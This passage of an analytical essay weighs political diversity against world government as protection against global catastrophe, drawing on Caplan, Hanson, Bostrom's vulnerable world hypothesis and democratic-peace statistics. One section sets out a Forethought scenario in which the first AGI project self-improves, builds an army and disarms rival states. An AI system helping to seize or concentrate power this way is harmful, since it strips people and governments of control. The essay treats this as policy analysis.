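| Cheap genetic screening for personality, which parents control | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
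| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

These figures imply that he saw at most about a one in five chance of the world uniting in that time, since a higher chance would push the overall estimate above 5%. They also suggest that convergence on one political model is much less dangerous than a merger into one state.

Independence might restore variety even if every country became totalitarian. If each country had a 1% chance of liberalizing in any decade, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 3% with three countries and 85% with 190. Caplan makes a similar point about George Orwell's novel *1984*, in which three totalitarian powers share the world. Elites in such a world would see no better society, but a breakaway state might liberalize and make the others look bad. However, its neighbours might crush it, as Soviet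 tanks did in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.

Nick Bostrom objected that a democratic world government might prevent a totalitarian one better than the present arrangement does. Caplan agreed that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, but he thought there was at least a modest chance that it would later become totalitarian, in which case nobody outside could help.

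### One bad period, or one bad goal

Hanson fears a world government for a different reason, which depends on how long humanity hopes to last. He imagines someone whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when it turns suicidal. To live for 83 years, that person needs a thousand months in a row without such a mood. A world government's mood and sanity would also change, and it would have to avoid destroying itself for far longer. If its mood changed once a century, it would have ten billion moods in a trillion years. To have an even chance of surviving them all, it would need a risk of self-destruction of about one in 14 billion per century.

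Readers of Overcoming Bias replied that institutions slow such changes down. One wrote that in the United States a new mood has to last about four years before its supporters can win a majority in Congress. Public opinion also tends to change gradually and meet resistance, so it rarely jumps to an extreme. Another reader assumed that a world government would destroy itself only if it stayed suicidal for a whole year, and that the annual chance of this equaled one person's chance of suicide, about 13 in 100,000. The government would then have a 98.7% chance of surviving a century but only a 26% chance of surviving 10,000 years.

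Slower politics therefore postpones Hanson's problem without solving it. A government could escape the problem only if its risk kept falling. If the risk were 1% in the first century and then halved every century, the total risk over all time would stay below 2%. Hanson's conclusion depends on whether institutions can keep getting safer, and no institution has existed long enough for us to know.

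Another reader's example was the Xhosa cattle-killing of 1856–57 in southern Africa. Many Xhosa slaughtered their cattle and destroyed their grain because they believed a prophecy, and tens of thousands starved. A minority refused and kept their herds. Independent decisions limited the damage even within one people, which fits the insurance claim. Independent governments give the same protection only if a self-destructive one cannot destroy the others too, and a large nuclear power perhaps could.

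In *Beware Competent World Govt*, a later post on the same blog, Hanson worries about a world government that works well. He doubts that today's forms of government could run the world for long, because they become less competent and accountable as they grow. Futarchy, a system he invented, might do better. Voters would choose measurable goals, and betting markets would pick the policies that traders expected to achieve them. A world government with a goal that ruled out the collapse of civilization might get humanity to the stars. But if its goal were to last as long as possible while pleasing its residents, it might stop any rival from emerging while its population lived comfortably and dwindled towards extinction.

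On this view, incompetence offers some protection, because a clumsy world government would probably break up before it could do permanent harm. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that a competent government would also narrow the range of goals people pursue, and that later corrections could not restore the lost variety.

### Nowhere to emigrate

Ilya Somin's essay for the Cato Institute emphasizes that people could not emigrate from a world government, or vote with their feet, as he calls it. Most voters have little reason to study politics, because a single ballot almost never decides an election. Migrants have good reason to choose carefully, because their choice decides which government they live under. Somin expects voters in a world democracy to be even worse informed than voters are now, because they would have to judge policies for places they know nothing about. Governments would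 also no longer compete for workers and businesses.

Emigration helped to bring down East Germany's dictatorship. Around three million people left the country before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. In September 1989 Hungary, still under communist rule, let East Germans cross its border into Austria, and the Wall opened two months later. But emigration can also help a dictator. In 1980 Fidel Castro let about 125,000 Cubans leave by boat from the port of Mariel, many of whom might otherwise have opposed him.

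The loss would also be smaller than Somin's argument suggests, because states already keep most people from moving. Fewer than 4% of the world's people live outside the country where they were born. Somin concedes that a world government might open borders and let people choose freely among its provinces, but he notes that many governments restrict movement even within their own territory. He would rather persuade separate states to admit more migrants.

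### Value lock-in and the exploratory world

A world order could also fix people's values in place. William MacAskill calls this value lock-in, and compares the present to molten glass, which people can still shape before it sets. His main example is ancient China, where many philosophies competed during the Hundred Schools of Thought period before Confucianism won official support. He thinks artificial intelligence could preserve a set of values for millions of years, because machines could keep pursuing the same goals without ageing. He would prefer to remove the risk of lock-in altogether, and to do so openly, so that nobody feels pressure to seize control first. If some values must win, he wants them to be "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory".

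In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, on the blog Crooked Timber, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) objects that MacAskill says little about what sustains such variety. He points out that the age of the Hundred Schools was also the Warring States period, when no emperor ruled all of China, and he sees the same mixture of war and intellectual energy in Renaissance Italy. A complex division of labour or free speech might also produce variety, but he thinks anyone who fears rigid values should study the institutions that prevent empire. He also doubts that technology by itself makes values more uniform, because the invention of writing greatly increased the number of ideas in circulation.

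In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), Schliesser distinguishes wanting many values to survive from accepting deep moral disagreement, which requires tolerating closed-minded people as well as those who like to explore. Strict religious communities may resist a "morally exploratory" world as one more attempt to impose foreign values. This is a practical problem for MacAskill, since groups that refuse to explore may be the most likely to keep a different way of life going.

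MacAskill and Toby Ord have also proposed a long reflection, a period in which humanity would make itself safe and then debate its values before taking any irreversible step. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, reply that an economy growing by 3% a year would be roughly 360 times larger after two centuries. A society that wanted to finish its debate before such a change would have to hold back growth, and they suspect it could do so only by illiberal means.

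### How AI might create a single power

*AGI and World Government* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, describes a route to world government that nobody would need to plan. The leaders of the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would decide whose instructions and values the system follows. If the AI then rapidly improved itself, the leaders might be able to automate the economy, build an army, disarm other states and stop anyone from catching up.

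How likely this is depends on the speed of improvement and the size of the project's lead. With a three-month lead, an AI whose ability doubles every month would be eight times as capable as its rival, but one whose ability doubles every year would be only about 19% more capable. Caplan thought modern communications would prevent anyone from keeping a breakthrough to themselves long enough. Forethought's note accepts that competitors might soon catch up, but says we cannot rule out a very fast and concentrated advance.

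Existing governments could still seize a company that became too powerful, or demand a copy of another state's AI by threatening war or withholding parts for chip factories. These checks would be weaker against an alliance that included the main military powers and the whole chip industry. Yet the note tentatively favours an alliance of democracies, under a temporary agreement with fixed voting shares, because one member could oppose another that turned authoritarian. Countries outside the alliance would receive benefits and guarantees of their independence.

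This plan would replace some of the checks between rivals with checks among partners that all have the same political model. The note measures moral diversity mainly by the number of people with a say, so it treats going from one ruler to a hundred million citizens as a far bigger gain than going from there to eight billion. But a hundred million people in similar countries could share a mistake that outsiders would notice. The note does give a reason to fear a world electorate. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project.

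Goldstein and Salib are more sceptical that a single dominant power could emerge. They point out that a leading argument for lock-in through AI assumes a dominant institution with no military or economic rival, and that no such institution has ever existed. They think elections, separated powers and individual rights work against one, and that groups in a plural society would have little reason to hand over power permanently. This is a good reply to the idea that rival powers would agree to create a dominant institution, but a weaker reply to the possibility that a fast-moving project might not need their agreement.

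### Correction from inside

A constitutional government can correct itself without outside rivals. Goldstein and Salib argue that voters only have to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, even if they don't know which policy is best. The losers, they argue, accept defeat because they expect another chance. A world democracy's economic model could therefore be wrong without being permanent.

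In *Polarization, diversity, and democratic robustness*, Bednar (2021) describes the American constitution as diverse, redundant and modular. For example, it is diverse in that the president, legislature and courts are chosen in different ways, redundant in that several bodies can block the same abuse, and modular in that a bad governor in one state need not damage the other 49. Bednar also writes in *Federalism and Polarization* that federalism "builds in a repository for diversity".

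These safeguards can fail together. Bednar warns that polarization leads people to avoid those who disagree with them, lets leaders exploit fear of the other side, and pushes each group to punish members who depart from its official position. If loyal members of a would-be dictator's party control the presidency, the legislature and the courts, the three branches may give little more protection than one.

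Voting a government out also does little good when the opposition shares its mistake. France had about ten governments between 1932 and early 1936, and all of them kept the franc on gold. Comparing France with countries that had left gold showed the error more clearly than French elections did.

Somin asks how long a democratic world government would stay democratic. If it had a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, the chance of that happening within a century would be 63%. (Somin gives 37%, which is the chance that it would stay democratic.) With ten separate democracies, each at the same risk, the chance that all ten would fall within the century is only about 1%, provided they fell independently. The 1930s showed that democracies may not fall independently, since dictators came to power in one European country after another.

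Evidence from existing democracies suggests that 1% is a reasonable guess. *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) found that most democracies since 1900 have avoided serious decline, but that 36 have broken down since 1993. If there were about 90 democracies at a time, that is roughly 1.5% a year. Only one in five democracies that began to decline avoided breakdown. Many of these were young or poor, so an established democracy should do better, but a world government would also include the populations of young and poor democracies. In a 2008 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, Somin noted that totalitarian movements had never taken over a long-established democracy. His later essay is less reassuring, and cites Donald Trump's refusal to accept the result of the 2020 election.

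Democracies today also get some help from abroad in correcting their errors. When Polish voters removed their governing party in October 2023, the European Union had been withholding billions of euros from Poland over the Polish government's treatment of judges. Nobody knows how much this affected the election, but no outside body could put such pressure on a world government.

### Rivals as an excuse for repression

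Rivals can also make governments worse. When Caplan summarized his argument on Econlib in 2005, a reader replied that a world government would have no foreign enemy to blame, so a would-be dictator would lose the usual excuse for emergency powers. Hitler blamed Germany's troubles on reparations after the First World War, and Castro blamed the United States for Cuba's. Caplan cites Orwell's idea that hostile totalitarian states "prop one another up", because each gives the others a reason to keep their people in a warlike frame of mind.

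A dictator without foreign rivals can still find enemies at home. In 1937 and 1938 Stalin's police executed nearly 700,000 people, many of them for supposed spying or sabotage. A world government could not accuse people of working for a foreign power, which is a real benefit of unity, but it could still accuse them of sabotage, or of betraying the revolution, as Mao's supporters did to teachers and party officials.

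## Dangers that any one state can impose on all

Independent states can show one another their mistakes, but any one of them can also cause a disaster that the others cannot keep out. If a laboratory in one country released a deadly virus that spread everywhere, careful laboratories in other countries would not protect them. The world is only as safe from such dangers as its least careful state, and each additional state is one more that might be careless. This is a strong objection to the claim that political diversity works as insurance, because it holds even if different political models fail separately.

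### Best-shot and weakest-link goods

A public good benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to provide it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that such goods depend on people's efforts in different ways. Everyone gets as much of a best-shot good as the best single effort provides, but only as much of a weakest-link good as the worst effort provides. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* describes Hirshleifer's example of a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each resident builds a dyke along part of the coast. A rising sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island.

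People seem fairly willing to contribute to weakest-link goods. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the least free riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods. A resident of Anarchia who builds a low dyke gets flooded along with everyone else. But each resident has to trust all the others to build too. Suppose a dyke costs its builder 1 and protection from the sea is worth 2. With one neighbour who is 90% likely to build, a resident who builds can expect to gain 0.8. With eight such neighbours, the chance that they all build is only 43%, and the resident can expect to lose 0.14. A government that is willing to do its part may give up for the same reason.

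*Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly, 2009) reviews a book in which the economist Scott Barrett applies this distinction to global problems. The asteroid, polio and climate examples below are Barrett's.

| Task | Who has to succeed | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|
| Deflecting an asteroid | One capable country | Best-shot |
| Inventing a vaccine | One laboratory | Best-shot |
| Eradicating polio | Every country | Weakest-link |
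| Preventing the release of an engineered pathogen | Every country with a capable laboratory | Weakest-link |
| Preventing nuclear war | Every nuclear-armed state | Weakest-link |
| Slowing climate change | Most large polluters | In between |

The classification matters for policy, as Sandler (2006) found for counter-terrorism and the spread of weapons, but some tasks change category. A rocket that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, so the astronomer Carl Sagan thought that, without institutions that countries trust, a deflection system would make extinction more likely.

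Other dangers depend less on the weakest link than they seem to. Brooks points out that a resident of Anarchia can build a dyke around all their land, including the inland border. If two people share a square island equally, this makes each dyke 50% longer, but it works whatever the neighbour does. Similarly, a country can vaccinate its own people against polio, or close its borders to a virus, as New Zealand did for a time. But no country can keep out the smoke from a nuclear war.

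In the formula for collective failure, sound political models work like a best-shot good, because one is enough, while care works like a weakest-link good, because every state must be careful.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Technology may increase the number of actors who could ruin everyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest shades of grey (somewhat harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it.

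Bostrom's main example starts with the nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Leo Szilard thought of in 1933. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a piece of metal, two sheets of glass and a battery were enough. Some people would have built bombs out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what would happen, and hundreds of cities might have been destroyed.

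The hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition, which is the present one, has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that are illegal and that almost everyone abhors.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
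- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15% of the world's people or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, so his threshold is lower than collective failure. He regards his vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

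He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | Example | Source of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A physics experiment that everyone thinks is safe destroys the planet | Bad luck |
| 1 | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb at home | The few people who want destruction |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike would leave the attacker almost unharmed | A few powerful states with a strong incentive to attack |
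| 2b | Global warming is several times worse than it is | Very many people who each do a little harm for ordinary reasons |

Engineered pathogens could create a Type 1 vulnerability even if they were not easy to make. If a team of five semi-skilled people could build one crude atomic bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years.

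Rivalry can also make people accept risks that they would otherwise refuse. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations correctly showed that it would not. But in 1954 scientists expected an American hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. Bostrom asks what would have happened if Teller's colleagues had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and had needed ten more years of study to be sure. They might have tested the bomb anyway, for fear that Hitler would get one first.

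### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. One is to stop inventing, which would itself be a catastrophe, although governments could slow dangerous research and speed up protective research. Another is to change people's motives, but he estimates that halving the number of people who would use a Type 1 technology might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because a single user might be enough to cause a catastrophe. That leaves much more effective policing within states and much stronger governance among them.

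For policing, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone would wear a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software would pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or send police or a drone. If the system cost about $140 per person per year, governments could watch the whole world for less than 1% of its output. Bostrom warns that a discovery could become dangerous within days, so governments would have to build the system in advance, though they might not use it fully until such a discovery was made.

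Better policing would not stop states from attacking one another, and it might make war worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments with great power over their own people. A global authority could forbid a Type 2a weapon, inspect every country for it, and force reluctant governments to police their own territory. Bostrom argues that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a country that refused surveillance because its constitution protected privacy would endanger everyone, however well it governed itself otherwise. In that situation, the world could not safely let countries keep different political models on surveillance.

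Bostrom argues that the possibility of a black ball is one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason depends on how probable the hypothesis is. He does not conclude that governments should build any of this.

### A world system of governance

Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, argue that humanity will probably become much safer because it will probably become more united. They cite Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has about a one in six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. At that rate, the risk over a thousand years would be 84%. They expect the risk to fall once the world has institutions that greatly reduce war, settle disputes with authority that people accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. These institutions could form a world state or a union of sovereign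 states like the European Union.

They describe three ways in which such a system would cut the risk of extinction:

- Great powers would be less likely to fight. Jebari and Adler think only a war between great powers could use enough weapons to threaten extinction, and that even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan probably could not. If they are right, fewer than nine states could now ruin everyone with nuclear weapons.
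- Great powers would stop racing to build dangerous weapons. The Soviet Union could produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax spores.
- Governments would trust one another more. During the Covid-19 pandemic they hoarded protective equipment, and the Pentagon ran a secret campaign to make people fear Chinese vaccines. Governments could also spend less on their armed forces, which cost $2.4 trillion in 2023.

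Jebari and Adler do not estimate how much the risk would fall, and part of their argument is true by definition, because they define the system as one that significantly reduces war. Whether people could build an institution that fits this definition is a harder question. They also consider only extinction, so a world tyranny that kept its population alive would not count against the system.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that a world government would help enough. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so a world government would have roughly twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as the American government. Thorstad thinks this difference is too small to reassure anyone who believes the risk is high. Jebari and Adler answer that unity would remove the rivalry between states. This seems right, because governments can understand the dangers of an arms race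 and still join it for fear of losing.

Their prediction that the system will emerge is weaker than their account of its benefits. One route depends on liberal democracy spreading, which Fukuyama expected in 1992 but later became less sure of. That convergence on one political model would make the world safer from war but remove its protection against flaws in the model. The political scientist John Mearsheimer thinks powerful states will keep using international institutions for their own ends. Daniel Deudney proposes a more limited arrangement in which nobody could use nuclear weapons unless several separate authorities agreed. It would restrain the most dangerous weapons without creating a world state.

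### Forethought's model of powerholders

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* considers how many people should share power if artificial intelligence allowed a small group to take control of the future. Leaving aside fairness and legitimacy, its answer is about 10,000 to 1,000,000 people, provided they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do.

The basic model has three kinds of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" want to use the resources of distant space for what is truly good. "Rivals" want them for something incompatible with that. "Easygoers" are content with a good life nearby and do not compete for them. The value of the future depends on the bodhisattvas' share of those who compete, so if there are as many rivals as bodhisattvas, it reaches half its maximum on average. Adding powerholders helps until at least one is almost certain to be a bodhisattva or rival.

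A fourth kind, the "destroyer", reduces the value of the future to zero. The table assumes that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, as in Forethought's example. The table's last column adds one destroyer in 100,000 for illustration.

| Powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
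| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | Almost 0% |

A Forethought author guesses that the rate of destroyers is between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million. Across that range, adding powerholders helps until there are about 10,000, and does harm beyond that.

The higher figure of up to a million comes partly from causes that everyone values a little. If each person cares a thousandth as much about a shared cause as about a private project, at least 1,000 people must contribute together to make the shared cause worthwhile. Having more powerholders also exposes each of them to disagreement, but most of that benefit comes from increasing their number from one to between ten and a hundred.

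The author thinks one person probably couldn't destroy so much, since the others would probably be able to see the danger coming and demand safeguards. The figures also depend heavily on guesses about how common each kind of person is. People who seized power together would probably be much more alike than the model assumes. Fairness is another reason to share power widely, and the author's best guess is that the ideal number of people sharing it is higher than these models suggest.

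The model counts people with power, not states or political models. A world democracy with five billion voters would have five billion powerholders but only one state and one political model, while 200 dictatorships might have only 200 powerholders but many political models. We therefore cannot infer from the result how many countries the world should have. A democracy can also have a very large number of powerholders without a large risk from destroyers, as long as it prevents any one of them from acting without the rest.

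### Replies to the case for a global enforcer

A global enforcer might be more dangerous than the disasters it was meant to prevent. Bostrom himself describes a world government as a "single point of failure", since a harmful ideology or interest group might capture it and never allow alternatives. Bryan Caplan guesses that the risk of lasting totalitarianism would rise from 5% to 25% if all countries became one. Whoever took power later could also use the surveillance that governments had built for emergencies. Bostrom suggests that several independent bodies might have to consent before anyone could use such a system, but he does not claim to know how well this would work.

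Cheap vaccines, better masks and air filters would make a pandemic less deadly without surveillance. By definition they could not stop a true "black ball", a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it, but nobody knows whether such a technology is possible. Many governments have abused surveillance, while history offers no example yet of a black ball. A sceptic can reasonably give more weight to the danger of abuse, though this would be a poor argument if the first black ball left no survivors to learn from it.

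Critics also argue that states answer to their people better than a world body would. Bostrom accepts that a global institution would be further from individuals, might seem less legitimate, and could drift from the public interest. But by V-Dem's count, nearly three quarters of people live in autocracies. Even a very responsive government answers to its own citizens, and when it takes a risk with a pathogen, most of the people in danger live abroad. Accountability to citizens is a good reason to keep schools, taxes and courts under national control, but a weaker reason to let each country set its own safety standards for virus laboratories.

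### Common rules on a few dangers

Bostrom writes that global governance would have to prevent only disasters that could devastate civilization, such as wars between great powers and arms races in weapons of mass destruction. States with different constitutions could therefore accept the same rules on these few dangers and set their own policies on everything else.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed rules of this kind for artificial intelligence. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he told a parliamentary committee that nations should agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt an agreement. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that his proposed Manchester Compact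 would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The need for such rules is fairly clear. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems.

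The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia, and none of them would have to change its constitution to let inspectors test an AI system. Incident reporting may work better under some political systems than others, since a government that punishes people for reporting bad news is likely to receive fewer honest reports. The compact is only a proposal, and countries outside the G20 could become its weakest point if they learned to build equally powerful systems.

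Barrett credits part of the success of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, to its trade sanctions. Once enough countries had joined, staying out became expensive. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change limited the emissions of only 38 wealthy countries and left more than 150 others free to rely on those countries' cuts. Anomaly adds that the chemicals that damage ozone had cheap substitutes, while fossil fuels did not.

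Common rules work best when there are few places to inspect. A country can open its uranium plants or its largest data centres to foreign inspectors under almost any constitution. If everyone could make a deadly pathogen at home, the rules would have to cover every home, and countries could no longer have different privacy laws. Bostrom therefore suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that individuals do not own the synthesis machines. Such measures also protect political diversity, because they keep the number of dangerous actors small enough to supervise without watching everyone.

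### Whether different political models add to the danger

The number of armed states clearly affects the risk that one of them ruins everyone, but the effect of having several political models is less obvious. Suppose three models give a state a 0.1%, 1% or 1.9% chance of ruining everyone over a century. If nine dangerous states are divided evenly among the three, the total risk is 8.7%, almost the same as if all nine had a 1% chance. If all nine adopted the most careful model, the risk would be 0.9%, and if all nine adopted the most reckless, it would be 15.9%. Convergence on a careful model is therefore much safer than variety, and convergence on a reckless one is much more dangerous.

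The Cold War does not clearly show which model is more careful. Jebari and Adler describe recklessness in both the American nuclear programme and the Soviet biological one, and attribute it to competition. Secrecy probably made the Soviet programme worse, since officials spent more than a decade blaming the anthrax deaths of 1979 on contaminated meat. Control over weapons also varied within each country. Bostrom cites a claim that, for much of the Cold War, American commanders several ranks below the president had authority to launch nuclear weapons. The leaders of the attempted coup of August 1991 held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases. Counting states can therefore greatly underestimate the number of people able to start a disaster.

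Diversity can increase danger when governments or scientists judge risks differently. Suppose 30 laboratories discover the same dangerous method, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 79%. If they always reach the same judgement, it is 5%. Bostrom and his colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse, and it can arise even when everyone means well. Independent judgement protects the world against shared mistakes, but it raises the risk when one mistake is enough to cause disaster.

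A shared rule can reverse the result. If no laboratory could publish until a majority agreed, 30 independent laboratories would almost never make the mistake, while 30 that thought alike would still make it 5% of the time.

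## War and agreement between unlike systems

Binding global rules on laboratories or weapons programmes require governments to trust one another enough to sign them. If states with different political systems fight more often than similar states, or find it harder to agree, then political diversity raises the risk that a single actor will cause a catastrophe for everyone.

### Raymond Aron's two kinds of system

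In his classic *Peace and War* (1962), the French sociologist Raymond Aron called an international system homogeneous if its states are of the same type and share an idea of politics, and heterogeneous if they rest on different principles and appeal to contradictory values.

Europe's monarchies formed a fairly homogeneous system between the end of the wars of religion and the French Revolution. They fought often, but mostly over provinces and successions, and a king who lost a war usually kept his throne. After 1789 a French victory could end the monarchy in the defeated country. During the Cold War, too, leaders on each side believed defeat would destroy their whole social order. Some also had to worry about the other side's sympathizers at home, such as the large communist parties of France and Italy, so a foreign conflict could turn into a domestic one.

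Aron's argument is therefore mainly about how much is at stake in a war. A world of similar states could have more wars than a divided one and still be safer, if its wars stayed limited.

### How rulers come to fear a foreign ideology

In *The Clash of Ideologies*, the political scientist Mark Haas (2012) describes how ideological difference makes leaders feel threatened. They tend to assume that a government with opposite principles will eventually turn hostile, even if it is cooperating now. They also fear that its success will inspire people at home who share its ideas and help them take power. Converting the rival to their own system seems to remove both dangers, so leaders have a reason to try it, sometimes by force. Stalin told a Yugoslav communist in April 1945 that "everyone imposes his own system as far as his army can reach".

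Fear of subversion hindered cooperation against Germany in the 1930s. France and Britain had strong reasons to ally with the Soviet Union, but many of their conservatives feared communism as well as Hitler. Léon Blum, the French prime minister, complained to his ambassador in Moscow that fear of communism was neutralizing fear of Germany. In the spring of 1939 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, threatened to resign rather than sign an alliance with the Soviets. That August, Stalin and Hitler made a pact despite having spent years denouncing each other's ideologies. It lasted 22 months. Haas accepts that ideological enemies can cooperate, but finds that they need unusually strong reasons and that their alliances often form late or break up early.

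John Owen (2002), in *The Foreign Imposition of Domestic Institutions*, counted 198 cases between 1555 and 2000 in which a state used force to promote particular institutions in another country. They cluster in three periods, roughly the wars of religion, the decades after the French Revolution, and the twentieth century. States of several types did this, usually to spread their own institutions, and they tended to target unstable countries in strategically important places. Owen concludes that such interventions are most likely when ideological tension is high and a great power also needs to expand its influence. The great power can then bring a smaller state over to its side by keeping a friendly faction in power there.

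Foreign interventions to change a country's political system often fail to produce the intended one. Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten found in *International Security* that foreign-imposed regime changes seldom led to democracy. West Germany and Japan after 1945 are the famous exceptions, and both had favourable conditions, including wealth and industry.

James Fearon's *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (2013) gives a reason for such wars that does not depend on fear of ideas. A dictator can gain from conquest by taxing the new subjects. A democracy gains less, because it would have to give the conquered people political rights or stop being a democracy. Two democracies therefore have little to fear from each other, but a democracy next to a dictatorship has to pay for an army, and it may attack to replace the dictatorship and save that expense.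 Two dictatorships also have to arm against each other, so in this model the danger comes from dictatorship, and a world of identical dictatorships would not be safe.

### Counting disputes between pairs of states

Most statistical studies of the question compare pairs of countries, one year at a time. They count either wars or militarized disputes, a wider category that includes threats and shows of force.

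The best-known finding is the democratic peace: democracies rarely or never go to war with one another. Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025) traces this research to Dean Babst, who in 1964 checked a list of 116 major wars from 1789 to 1941 and found none between two independent countries with elected governments. Democracies do fight other kinds of state, and not always in self-defence. Researchers disagree about why democracies rarely fight each other. One explanation is that voters punish leaders who back down from public threats, so a democracy's threats are easier to believe and its opponents are less likely to miscalculate. Another, from Owen, is that liberal citizens trust countries they see as liberal. In 1812, for example, Americans went to war with Britain, which they saw as a monarchy.

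Some third factor, such as wealth, might produce both democracy and peace. Kosuke Imai and James Lo's *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (2021) calculates that such a factor would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs to account for the link between the two. By this measure, the link is at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer.

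But two democracies might be at peace because they are democratic or because they are alike. Pairs of autocracies can help separate these explanations. Suzanne Werner (2000) studied disputes between 1816 and 1985 and found that politically similar states stayed at peace longer, even after accounting for the effect of democracy. She suggested that such states quarrel less about each other's domestic politics. In *An Interactive Model of the Democratic Peace*, Altman, Rojas-de-Galarreta and Urdinez (2018) cite a 2006 study by D. Scott Bennett, which found that two autocracies were 35% less likely to come into conflict than a democracy and an autocracy, and two democracies were 55% less likely. For wars alone, two democracies were 82% less likely to fight than two autocracies.

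*Dictatorial Peace?* (Peceny, Beer and Sanchez-Terry 2002) examined different kinds of dictatorship after 1945. No two military regimes had gone to war with each other, nor had any two personalist dictators (rulers whose power rests on themselves and not on a party or army). Yet such pairs had militarized disputes about as often as mixed pairs did. Pairs of single-party states had fewer disputes than mixed pairs, but they were the only pairs of similar dictatorships to have fought a war. The evidence for a peace among dictators is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the democratic peace.

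Altman and colleagues measured similarity and democracy together, using V-Dem scores from 1900 to 2000. War was rare, with 583 cases in about 606,000 observations. On a 100-point scale, each extra point of difference between two countries was associated with about 3% higher odds of war, and each extra point in their average level of democracy with about 4% lower odds. The table applies these estimates to three imaginary pairs of countries.

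| Democracy scores of the two countries | Odds of war, compared with two autocracies |
|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 1 |
| 10 and 90 | 1.9 |
| 90 and 90 | 0.03 |

Replacing one of two autocracies with a democracy nearly doubles the odds of war between them, while replacing both cuts the odds by about 97%. Countries with similar systems are less likely to fight, but which system they share matters much more. If every country became an autocracy, war would become only modestly less likely, and everyone would be exposed to the faults of autocracy.

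### Whether the effect of difference is fading

Gartzke and Weisiger argue in *Permanent Friends?* (2012) that the importance of political difference depends on the mix of regimes in the world. Democracies have a reason to stick together when they are few and surrounded by powerful autocracies. As democracies become more common, the shared threat recedes and their other disputes matter more.

They tested this on 634,684 observations of pairs of countries between 1816 and 2000, a period in which democracies rose from about 3% of states to a maximum of 46%. In their main model, a complete difference in regime multiplied the odds of a dispute by an estimated 11 or so when 3% of states were democracies, but only by about 1.2 when 46% were. Over the same range, the estimated yearly chance of a dispute almost tripled for two full democracies, to about 0.06%, and fell to roughly 0.07% for a full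 democracy and a full autocracy.

Other researchers dispute the result. *Democratic Peace Holds After Correcting Data and Imputation Errors* summarizes a reanalysis by Allan Dafoe, John Oneal and Bruce Russett, who concluded that democracies had become more peaceful towards one another as their share of the world grew. *Built to last* (2016) also reports errors in later tests by Gartzke and Weisiger, and finds that a strong community of democracies reduces armed disputes worldwide. These corrections make a decline in the democratic peace doubtful. But four fifths of the world's states have never been democracies at once, so forecasts of how peaceful such a world would be rest on extrapolation.

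### Similar enemies and dissimilar friends

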